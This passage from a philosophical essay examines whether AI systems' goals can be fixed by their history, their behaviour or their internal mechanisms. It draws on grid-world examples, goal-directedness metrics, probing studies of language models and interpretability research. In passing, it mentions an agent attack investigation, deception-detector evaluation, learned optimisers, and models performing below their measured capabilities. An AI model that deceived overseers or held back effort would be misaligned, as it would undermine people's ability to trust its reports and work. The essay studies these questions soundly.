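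On this theory, the accidental planner's queue and map have functions as soon as the planner has a goal. Tugby examines Ernest Nagel's account of goals, which holds that a system has a goal when it can reach the same end by different paths and adjusts when something interferes. The accidental planner meets both conditions from the moment it exists, and so does Swampman when he looks for food.

This is more demanding than saying that a system maximises some quantity, since a quantity that equals 1 only for the path the system actually took doesn't describe what it would do if something got in its way. But some trivial cases still qualify. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom wherever one pushes it, and a pendulum settles at its lowest point after a gust of wind. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the parts of the system could vary independently. A steam engine's governor has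 spinning arms and lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast. If somebody disconnects the governor, its arms can turn at any speed whatever the engine is doing. The forces on the ball can't vary independently, because the laws of motion fix them together. The planner meets Nagel's requirement, since one can change its goal test without changing its map.

Tugby is not sure that the ball must be excluded. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so one could say the ball has a little and a homing missile has much more. This is acceptable if "goal" only describes how well a system copes with interference, but it means giving up the idea that a glacier or a ball has nothing to succeed or fail at.

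Tugby also doubts that one can define goals without using some notion of purpose. He suggests that many goals rest on powers, which are real features of a thing that point towards certain results, as solubility points towards dissolving. On this view even an electron's charge is directed at an end, but only complex systems that can adjust to interference have goals. The accidental planner has such a power whatever its origin. The drawback is that this view treats directedness as a basic feature of the world, whereas etiological theorists hoped to explain it by selection.

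The goals-first theory also has trouble with malfunction. Boorse says a diseased heart is defective because hearts typically pump. But if a pandemic stopped most hearts, those hearts would still be defective, so he counts what hearts have done over a long period. Tugby reports estimates of this period ranging from two lifetimes to a millennium. Past hearts therefore help set the standard, though as a record of what is typical rather than as the cause of present hearts. The accidental planner has no such record because it is the only one of its kind. If a stray charge changes its test to red, we can call this a malfunction only if we class the planner with those that people wrote.

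## Can behaviour alone fix the goal?

The accidental planner steers the robot exactly as the hand-written one does, so a criterion based only on behaviour must assign them the same goal. Such a criterion can also treat the four original systems on the coloured grid alike. We can apply it without knowing who made a system or what its training rewarded, which is useful when that history is missing or secret. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, could read what the agents wrote but could not examine their training.

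The best-known behavioural criterion comes from Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature.

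Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's parabola more easily than the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground, which leaves the shape of its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a game-playing computer, such as the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead, a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

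This gives Dennett an answer to the triviality objection. We can describe a glacier as maximising the ridge of rubble below it, but that description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from physics. But whether a description is useful depends on what the observer already knows and which alternatives she considers, so researchers have tried to make the idea precise.

### Agents and devices

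Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, it responds to its inputs by some rule, perhaps with occasional errors. If it is an agent, it chooses actions that serve some goal, again with occasional errors. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2. After the observer has seen some behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of that behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. M_d is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

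Suppose the robot goes right, right and down to the blue square on the three-by-three grid, and its only possible goals are blue and red. Let ε be the chance that an agent gets any given move wrong. An agent seeking blue would make these three moves with probability (1 − ε)³. This probability averages 1/4 over all values of ε from 0 to 1. For an agent seeking red, the first move is a mistake, and a similar calculation gives 1/72. If the two goals are equally likely, M_g is the mean of these two averages, 19/144, or about 0.13.

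In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a device reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. The robot makes each of its three moves under a different combination of the two, counting the start as its own combination. The observer knows nothing yet about how the device responds to any of these combinations, so each move has a probability of 1/4, and M_d is 1/64, or about 0.016. The probability that the robot is an agent is then about 89%.

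Longer runs can give clearer results. When an object in the researchers' grid world went straight to a magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away also counted as an agent, while objects that ran in circles or followed walls counted as devices. An object that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as a device until the researchers allowed for agents that change their goals. An observer's verdict on a drifting language model could also depend on whether the observer allows for changing goals.

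The result also depends on how the observer weighs simple descriptions against complicated ones, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective. If the observer halves a rule's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, the device hypothesis can never do much worse than the agent hypothesis, because a fairly short program can turn any goal into the matching behaviour. If the observer also penalises devices for computing time, almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes. The researchers suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The observer can't determine from the system's behaviour which penalty is right.

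### Scoring a policy against a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they produce a score instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), tells us how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. One calculates it as follows:

1. Choose a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number.
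2. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies form the set Π_U, which covers every level of competence at pursuing U.
3. Find the policy in Π_U that best predicts the actual policy π.
4. Measure how much better it predicts π than a uniform guess would.

In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

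The sum is over the decisions D, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and E_π is the average over what π does. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base-2 logarithms give the score in bits.

For a single choice, every policy in Π_U takes action a with probability

exp(βU(a)) / Σ_b exp(βU(b))

where the sum is over all the options b. If β is 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more reliably.

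Suppose the robot is on square 3, in the top right corner of the grid, with the blue square directly below. Moving down takes it to blue, moving left takes it to square 2, and moving up or right only bumps it against the edge. Let U be 1 for reaching blue and 0 otherwise. If the robot moves down with probability 0.7 and makes each other move with probability 0.1, the best prediction has exp(β) = 7, which matches these probabilities exactly. The score is

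0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 2 ≈ 0.64 bits

A robot that always moves down scores 2 bits, the maximum for one choice among four, while one that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they contain more decisions. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for the goal, not how strongly the system wants it.

The instructed policy shows why the choice of U matters. Suppose it starts on square 9, where moving up leads to blue and moving left leads to red, and it always goes to the colour its input names, which is blue half the time and red the other half. It scores only 0.21 bits for the goal of reaching blue, because it goes to red in half of its runs. It scores the full 2 bits for the goal of reaching whichever colour the input names. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed such a system is requires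 including the instruction among the relevant variables. But both goals score 2 bits if we look only at runs in which the input says "blue", so whether the policy's goal is to reach blue or to follow the instruction depends on which runs we count.

### Goals invented to fit

Suppose the robot's steering jams, so on square 3 it always tries to move up and hits the edge. We can define a utility function that gives 1 for moving up and 0 for anything else. The jammed robot scores 2 bits on this function, as much as a robot that never misses blue. For any policy π that gives every move a nonzero probability, we can set U(a) = log π(a), and with β = 1 the prediction matches the policy exactly. This brings back the triviality objection, because we have again chosen the target after seeing the result.

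MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that we can restrict what the utility function depends on. For example, it could depend on where the robot ends up but not on the move itself. The jammed robot's highest score falls as we allow fewer utility functions.

| What the utility function may depend on | Best-fitting goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's move | Move up | 2 bits |
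| The square where it ends up | Stay on square 3 | 1 bit |
| Whether that square is blue | Avoid blue | 0.42 bits |

The score in the middle row is lower because moving right would also leave the robot on square 3. In the last row, the robot gets a positive score because reliably avoiding an outcome also counts as evidence of a goal under MEG. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative instead.

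Restricting the goals therefore helps, but somebody has to choose the restriction, and it can hide a real goal. If a robot seeks warm squares and the observer considers only colours, the robot may look aimless. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score might mean only that nobody measured the right thing.

Another possible remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions. This would rule out a target such as one exact path of fifty squares, but it wouldn't favour "reach blue" over "move up", which is at least as simple. How simple a goal is also depends on the language in which we describe it. According to Orseau and colleagues, this matters less as evidence accumulates, because the data soon outweigh the prior. That holds only when the goals predict different behaviour, since observations that two goals predict equally well can't decide between them.

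Testing the robot in new situations is more effective. If we place the jammed robot on square 9, it moves up to the blue square, which refutes "avoid blue". If we place it on square 1, it keeps bumping against the top edge instead of going right towards square 3, which refutes "stay on square 3". But "move up" still predicts everything the robot does. The best objection to treating "move up" as a goal is that it only repeats the mechanical rule, so calling it a goal predicts nothing more. Orseau and colleagues' comparison with devices helps here because it requires a goal to do better than a simple rule of response.

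A goal can look sensible and fit the behaviour well without being the one that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a windy grid world with a cliff, where a policy received a reward for reaching a goal region. They calculated optimal policies for regions of one to four squares, then scored each policy against its true reward and against a utility function that a small neural network had fitted to its behaviour. With four goal squares, the true reward scored 18.9 and the fitted function 35.4, in natural logarithms. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better. An observer who chose the higher-scoring function would conclude that the other squares were not part of the policy's goal, although they earned the same reward.

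Behaviour can also fail to show whether an agent pursues something as a means or as an end. Suppose the robot can recharge only on the blue square, and its moves affect its battery only by determining where it ends up. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues implies that the robot will score at least as high for reaching that square as for recharging. We would have to move the charger to find out which of the two the robot is after.

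### What if the moves had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the ground is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

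0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that knows this should choose left, because it will then probably slide to the right, where the cheese is. It should also choose left if somebody moves the cheese to the left and the ice stays as it was.

A further experiment can distinguish the goal from the means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. It would still respond to changes in how it gets the cheese, so cheese is the goal.

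We can run the test on the grid by swapping the robot's controls, so that the command "right" moves it left. The result may depend on whether we consider the system alone or together with the process that made it.

| System | Adapts by itself? | Would its maker have made it differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes, once its map includes the change | Not needed |
| In-context learner | Probably, after some episodes with the new controls | Not needed |
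| Rewarded policy with frozen weights | No | Yes, training would have favoured other commands |
| Random table that nobody has tested | No | No |
| Random table that an engineer kept because it worked | No | Yes, she would have kept a different table |

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat, taken together with the process that created it, as an agent. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

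If we consider each system alone, Kenton and colleagues' criterion nearly reverses the verdicts of Butlin, who counts the frozen policy as an agent but not the planner. If we include the process that created the system, the criterion depends on history, which it had seemed not to need. Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. An etiological theorist could agree, but would ask which effects actually explain the system, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask what the process would have done if the effects had been different.

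Counting the creation process as part of the agent also makes the test too easy to pass. Zebra stripes together with their evolution would pass, because selection would presumably not have favoured stripes if they had attracted biting flies. Yet stripes don't pursue anything, even though they have a function. Counting the creation process also raises the question of what has the goal. If the agent is the training process and the policy together, "reach blue" is the goal of something that stopped operating when the engineers ended training, even though the policy still goes to blue.

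The test has two other difficulties. First, a system can adapt only to changes it knows about. A planner with an outdated map would keep giving the old commands, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it didn't care where it went. Second, the result depends on how the observer models the situation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the observer leaves the cheese out of the model, their method will identify the mouse's position as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method treats some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms" without defining the term. They show that an observer can model the same mouse with or without these variables, and that the method finds an agent only when they are included.

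### Lack of skill or lack of effort?

A robot that reaches blue with probability 0.7 scores 0.64 bits whether it misses because its colour sensor is poor or because it only slightly prefers blue. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

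GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A model that does its best scores 1 even if its best isn't very good.

The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. They used its errors to simulate how high its towers would be if it estimated every block that well and stacked the two that seemed tallest. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 centimetres but its towers average 16, its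 score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and in a third it also had to build them. To make the building harder, the researchers replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant passages from Wikipedia to 20% of the replies. A final task combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

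Most of the models did worse than their skills allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 centimetres, differed by far less than the typical error.

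The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks and differed from their ranking by performance. For example, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when it only had to build them, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The length of the context didn't explain why models measured less carefully in larger tasks. The researchers also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results and discouragement made them worse, but even the improved results fell well short of what its skills allowed.

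This is good evidence that the models could have done better, but weaker evidence that they lacked the goal. A model could be good at each skill and still be bad at combining them. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, which makes this explanation less likely. But a model could know that it should measure first without knowing how many measurements are enough. The researchers also left out runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred, and these might have included some of the clearest failures, whether from lacking the skill or lacking the goal.

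*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal states because of some of the same difficulties. Arghal, Chen and colleagues note that a system that consistently fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. They also report that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds behavioural measures unreliable when goals are vague or several agents interact.

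### A mistake or the aim?

All these methods have trouble when a system could be making a mistake. Suppose the lighting on the grid turns yellow and the rewarded policy goes to a purple square. We could say that it wants blue but mistakes purple for blue in yellow light. We could also say that it recognises both colours correctly, and wants blue in white light and purple in yellow light. Both descriptions predict the same moves in both kinds of light.

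More tests might help. If the robot switched on a white lamp before moving, even when doing so had a drawback, this would suggest that it wanted to avoid mistaking the colour. But a policy with frozen weights that had never encountered a lamp would probably ignore it, whichever description of its goal was correct.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate a similar problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines in the same way when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Smith and colleagues recommend comparable tests for language models but warn that a model's beliefs and goals may not be determinate enough for such tests to reveal.

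Arghal and colleagues mention a result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can in principle identify a system's goal. The result assumes that the observer can design the system's environments, and that the system always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new ones. But assuming that the system always acts optimally already rules out the possibility that it went to purple by mistake. Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are strict limits on what we can infer about a system's goals when its picture of the world is inaccurate.

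Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept all this and reply that if two descriptions predict equally well in every possible test, there is no further fact about which goal the system really has. This position is consistent, and it may be enough for predicting where the robot will go next. But it doesn't allow her to say that the robot made a mistake by going to purple, unless she gets the standard from somewhere else, such as its training or its instructions.

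Everitt and colleagues take their standard from the prompt, which asked for two towers as nearly equal as possible. By that standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell short. They also note that developers may have trained models to finish tasks quickly and keep their answers short. A model whose goal was a fairly good result with as few measurements as possible might have done what Gemini 1.5 Pro did, measuring each block once and then starting to build, and it would have achieved its goal.

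## Can internal mechanism fix the goal?

The two goals that could explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once might correspond to different states inside the model. Under a mechanistic criterion, we attribute goals by looking at such states. In a simple version, a system has a goal if an internal state specifies an outcome and steers the system's choice of actions towards it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a stricter definition. Under it, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in well, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. The simple version doesn't require search, because a network might represent where it is going and have learned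 which way to turn without comparing plans.

### Reading and replacing a goal

The hand-written planner has a goal under either definition, because anyone can find its goal test in the code and redirect the robot by replacing it.

If researchers changed a state in a neural network and the robot changed direction, that would be weaker evidence, because the state might only be a command such as "go down". To tell a goal from a command, they could make the same change with the robot on several squares. Suppose again that square 6 is blue, square 8 is red and a wall fills square 5.

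| Robot's square | Next move if a goal state is set to blue | Next move if it is set to red | Next move if a command state is set to "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Down | Down |
| 7 | Right | Right | Down, into the edge |
| 9 | Up | Left | Down, into the edge |

A goal state produces whichever move suits the agent's current square, rather than the same move everywhere, as a command would. If one edit to a network produced the right new moves from many squares, and in grids with different walls, the evidence for a goal state would be nearly as good as it is for the planner.

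The rewarded policy might fail this test. The instructed policy has to keep the colour somewhere in its activations, since the colour changes from one run to the next. But the rewarded policy always went to blue in training, so its preference for blue could be spread through its weights, with no separate state to replace. The system that the etiological account explains best might therefore not count as having a goal under the mechanistic criterion.

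### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, while it moved towards a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from empty to maze-like. They compared the model's moves with those of a search program that finds the shortest routes.

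The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Accuracy also fell from 100% on empty grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys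 with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

To see what the model represented, they trained probes on its activations just before it began to reason about its move. Each probe took these activations and the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as the model's own position, the goal, a wall or empty. A small neural network probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The neural network probe correctly labelled between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

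The probes' accuracy about the contents of squares fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. Another probe, which decoded the model's next ten moves at once, got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate with activations from before the reasoning, getting the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout and the longer route towards the next move.

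Choosing five moves at random would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because routes on a grid often repeat a move. A probe that had only learned to output "right" five times would also beat chance. Larger probes didn't consistently do better than smaller ones, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the mazes themselves, but the probes could still have learned which sequences were common.

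The decoded maps can help tell a mistake from a different goal, which is hard to do from behaviour alone. If the model heads for a square just left of the goal, and the decoded map puts the goal there, the model has probably misplaced the goal rather than pursued a different one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better, on average, than they fitted the decoded map, so the probe evidently missed some of the information the model had. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the goal and the model, but more candidates also make it easier to find a map on which a bad move looks right.

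### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe may find information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello moves. If the network's activations recorded only the moves so far, a probe that learned the rules of Othello in its own training could work out the position on the board even though the network never did. To rule this out, researchers edited the activations that the probe relied on, and the network's predicted moves changed as they would if the pieces on the board had changed. This result is better evidence that the network used the board position than the probes' low error rate of 1.7% in identifying the contents of squares.

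Arghal and colleagues tried something similar in preliminary experiments. They moved the goal or the model's position on the grid, ran the model on the changed grid, and copied activations from that run into the original one. The model's moves didn't change when they copied a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had found the map. They changed only when all the layers were copied at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move.

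These results are limited evidence about an internal goal. Copying every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and copying every layer just before the move may only carry over a move the model has already selected. The experiments confirm that the goal's location affects the model's moves, but they don't identify an internal state that steers them. Arghal and colleagues say that establishing causal links remains an open challenge.

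*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) provides a clearer case of information that a model has but doesn't use. The researchers could decode the purpose of a message's sender, but the model didn't act on it by default, only when they steered its activations. The sender's purpose also isn't necessarily the model's. A model that refuses to help a thief has to represent what the thief wants, and this representation affects its output by leading it to refuse.

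Some of the best evidence of a state that steers a model towards an outcome comes from poetry. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads to it. After a line ending in "grab it", the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green". The earlier words in the line changed to lead up to the new ending, much as a robot's moves should change when someone edits its goal. But the outcome here is only the last word of a line, and nobody has shown that the same kind of state controls a task lasting hours.

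Asking a model what its goals are would be easier than examining its internals, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* warns that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from invented answers. In the paper's experiments, models could sometimes notice and name known concepts whose representations had been injected into their activations. A model might therefore be able to report a goal state in some cases, but noticing an injected concept is different from knowing what is steering its own actions.

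### Intentions and desires

Iwan Williams has written about structural correspondences in language models and has also asked whether these models have anything like intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, he contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the intention leads someone to change the world to fit it.

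According to *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), Williams considers two candidates, function vectors and output features, and compares them with five features of human intentions. Function vectors are compact representations of tasks that can arise from examples in the context. Output features directly affect the probability of particular words, such as a planned rhyme.

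| Feature | What it means for an intention | Do the model's states have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Its function is to make the world fit its content | Plausibly, in some models |
| Distance in time | It can concern a later outcome | Yes, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Abstraction | More than one outcome could satisfy it | Yes |
| Commitment | It is fairly stable and resists reconsideration | Harder to establish |
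| Planning | It plays a central part in the agent's planning | Harder to establish |

Commitment is doubtful because words the model hasn't chosen still influence it. For example, a model that plans to end a line with "hat" often writes a line that would also suit "cat". Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are so in a different sense from ours. He says in the interview that the question may have no clear yes or no answer, because a state can have some features of intention and lack others.

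Friedman and Duede think the rhyming example doesn't count against commitment, because people also keep backup plans. Someone who intends to catch a train may walk to the station past the bus stop, in case the train is cancelled. The comparison is fair if the model would fall back on "cat" when "hat" stopped working, but not if both words merely happen to fit the same line. Researchers could test this by suppressing "hat" halfway through the line and checking whether the model switches to "cat".

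Goldstein and Levinstein argue confidently that language models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they also have desires and intentions. Their best evidence for these comes from coding agents, which divide a task into subgoals, write and test programs, and change their approach when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's request and intends to follow its current plan. But they point out that the user supplies the goal, that sessions typically begin without any memory of earlier ones, and that training, prompts and instructions may conflict. A small change in wording can also make a model behave very differently.

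The source of the goal shouldn't count against it, any more than it did for the planner. The lack of memory shows at most that the goal doesn't last beyond the session. Instability is a more serious problem, as Goldstein and Levinstein say, and they suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, and the one playing chess wants to win but has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps all sessions serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

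Experiments on the activations could help decide between these replies. Suppose researchers found one state associated with pleasing the user and another with winning at chess, and then suppressed the first. If the model still looked for winning moves against a user who had asked for an easy game, its goal of winning would apparently not depend on pleasing the user. If the model stopped trying to win, this would support the view that it has a single stable goal.

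### How much does looking inside depend on behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein think philosophers who identify beliefs and desires with internal states have an easier task, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. Friedman and Duede reply that having access to a state isn't enough to know what kind of state it is. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it, and a probe for what a model treats as true might not distinguish such acceptance from belief. To tell them apart, we would have to see whether the state changes with the evidence or with the practical situation.

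They borrow an argument from a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, because one has to know that birds fly before asking how feathers help. In a more detailed example, researchers first stimulated certain electric fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

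Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in a wide range of conditions, varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and what remains in its context. In the grid, for example, if every blue square in an experiment is in the right-hand column, researchers can't use a probe to distinguish a state for "blue" from a state for "right-hand column". Moving the squares helps them distinguish the two, and so does watching where the robot goes.

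This argument is about how to choose and interpret experiments on a model's internals, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that such experiments are useless. Behavioural tests can't replace them, because two goals may lead to the same moves in every test anyone has tried. In practice, researchers can use behaviour to form a hypothesis about what a state might be for, then edit the state to see whether it affects what the model does.

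### What makes a state about blue?

A computer stores colours as numbers, so the planner's goal test, which we have taken to be about blue squares, may instead check whether a square's colour is 3. The camera's software writes 3 when it detects a blue square. Suppose that in yellow light it also writes 3 for a purple square, and the robot goes to it. We could say that the planner's goal is a blue square and it has the wrong information, or that its goal is a square marked 3 and it has succeeded. Replacing the 3 with another number would show that the test controls the robot, but not what the 3 stands for.

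If the programmer wrote a note saying that 3 means blue, her intention gives us an answer, as deployment functions do. A trained network has no such note. Suppose it has an activation pattern that occurs for blue squares in white light and for purple squares in yellow light, and the network steers towards whatever produces the pattern. If a state is about everything that reliably causes it, this one is about both kinds of square, and the network makes no mistake when it goes to a purple one.

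Looking instead at what the state brings about seems appropriate for a goal, but the same problem arises because the state brings the robot to blue squares in white light and purple ones in yellow light. We could say the state is about what it brings about when everything is working properly, but that requires a standard for working properly.

The etiological account provides a standard for error, since it counts the trip to purple as a mistake if training kept the pattern because it led to blue squares. Mechanistic criteria often rely on such a standard without emphasizing it. Friedman and Duede explain that the "function" in Williams's directive function can be read in Larry Wright's sense, which depends on why a thing exists, or in Robert Cummins's sense, which depends on what a part contributes to a larger system. The mechanistic criterion depends on history if we choose Wright's sense,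 and if we choose Cummins's, it has the same trouble identifying malfunction that his theory has elsewhere, since in yellow light the colour pattern contributes to reaching purple squares.

Even history may not give a unique answer. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Neander thinks the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. Williams follows Shea in treating the frog's similar behaviour as aimed at flies or nutritious objects, because catching these kept the behaviour in place. On an account like Neander's, the robot's colour state might represent a certain appearance to the camera, so it would be correct about the purple square in yellow light. On Shea's account, the state is wrong about the square because it represents blue.

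An operator who only wants to send the robot somewhere else has less need to answer these questions. She can replace the state and check that the robot changes course in the conditions that matter to her, without deciding what the state was about. But she would need an answer to say whether the robot's trip to the purple square was an error that the designers should correct or a success in pursuing an unwanted goal.

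### Can structure replace history?

Another theory holds that internal states represent things by sharing their structure, as a map does. Williams's example is place cells in a rat's brain. Each one is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to its goal. On the shared-structure theory, the planner's map could represent the grid, whatever the planner's history, because the links between the map's entries match the connections between the grid's squares.

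However, structure alone leaves too many possibilities. With a wall in square 5, the eight open squares form a ring (1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 8, 7, 4 and back to 1). We can match the entries on the planner's map to the squares in 16 ways that keep neighbours next to each other, because we can turn the ring to any of eight positions and also reverse it. In one of these matchings, the entry we call 6 stands for square 4, on the opposite side of the ring. That matching is just as exact, but it would give the planner a different goal.

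Williams accepts that matching structures are far too common to make something a representation. By chance, a pattern in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids. He therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

1. Processing inside the system must be causally sensitive to the relations between its internal states.
2. The system's success at its tasks must depend on how closely those relations match the relations between the things represented.

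Researchers can test the first condition by changing the relations and observing the effect, whatever the system's history. The second condition requires a standard of success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people know. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to answer correctly, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people usually write. Williams thinks the model's training determines which task it has. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, also thinks feedback from people can make giving true answers part of that task.

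Williams applies this to an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who changed the activations that seemed to encode where cities are. Moving these activations away from the correct locations made two language models worse at naming the country a city was in. This may be weaker evidence than it looks that the match with real geography helped the models succeed. Training had only taught them to predict text, so Williams argues that the researchers should have measured whether the models' answers became less probable, not less accurate. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the models relied more on patterns in how people write about cities.

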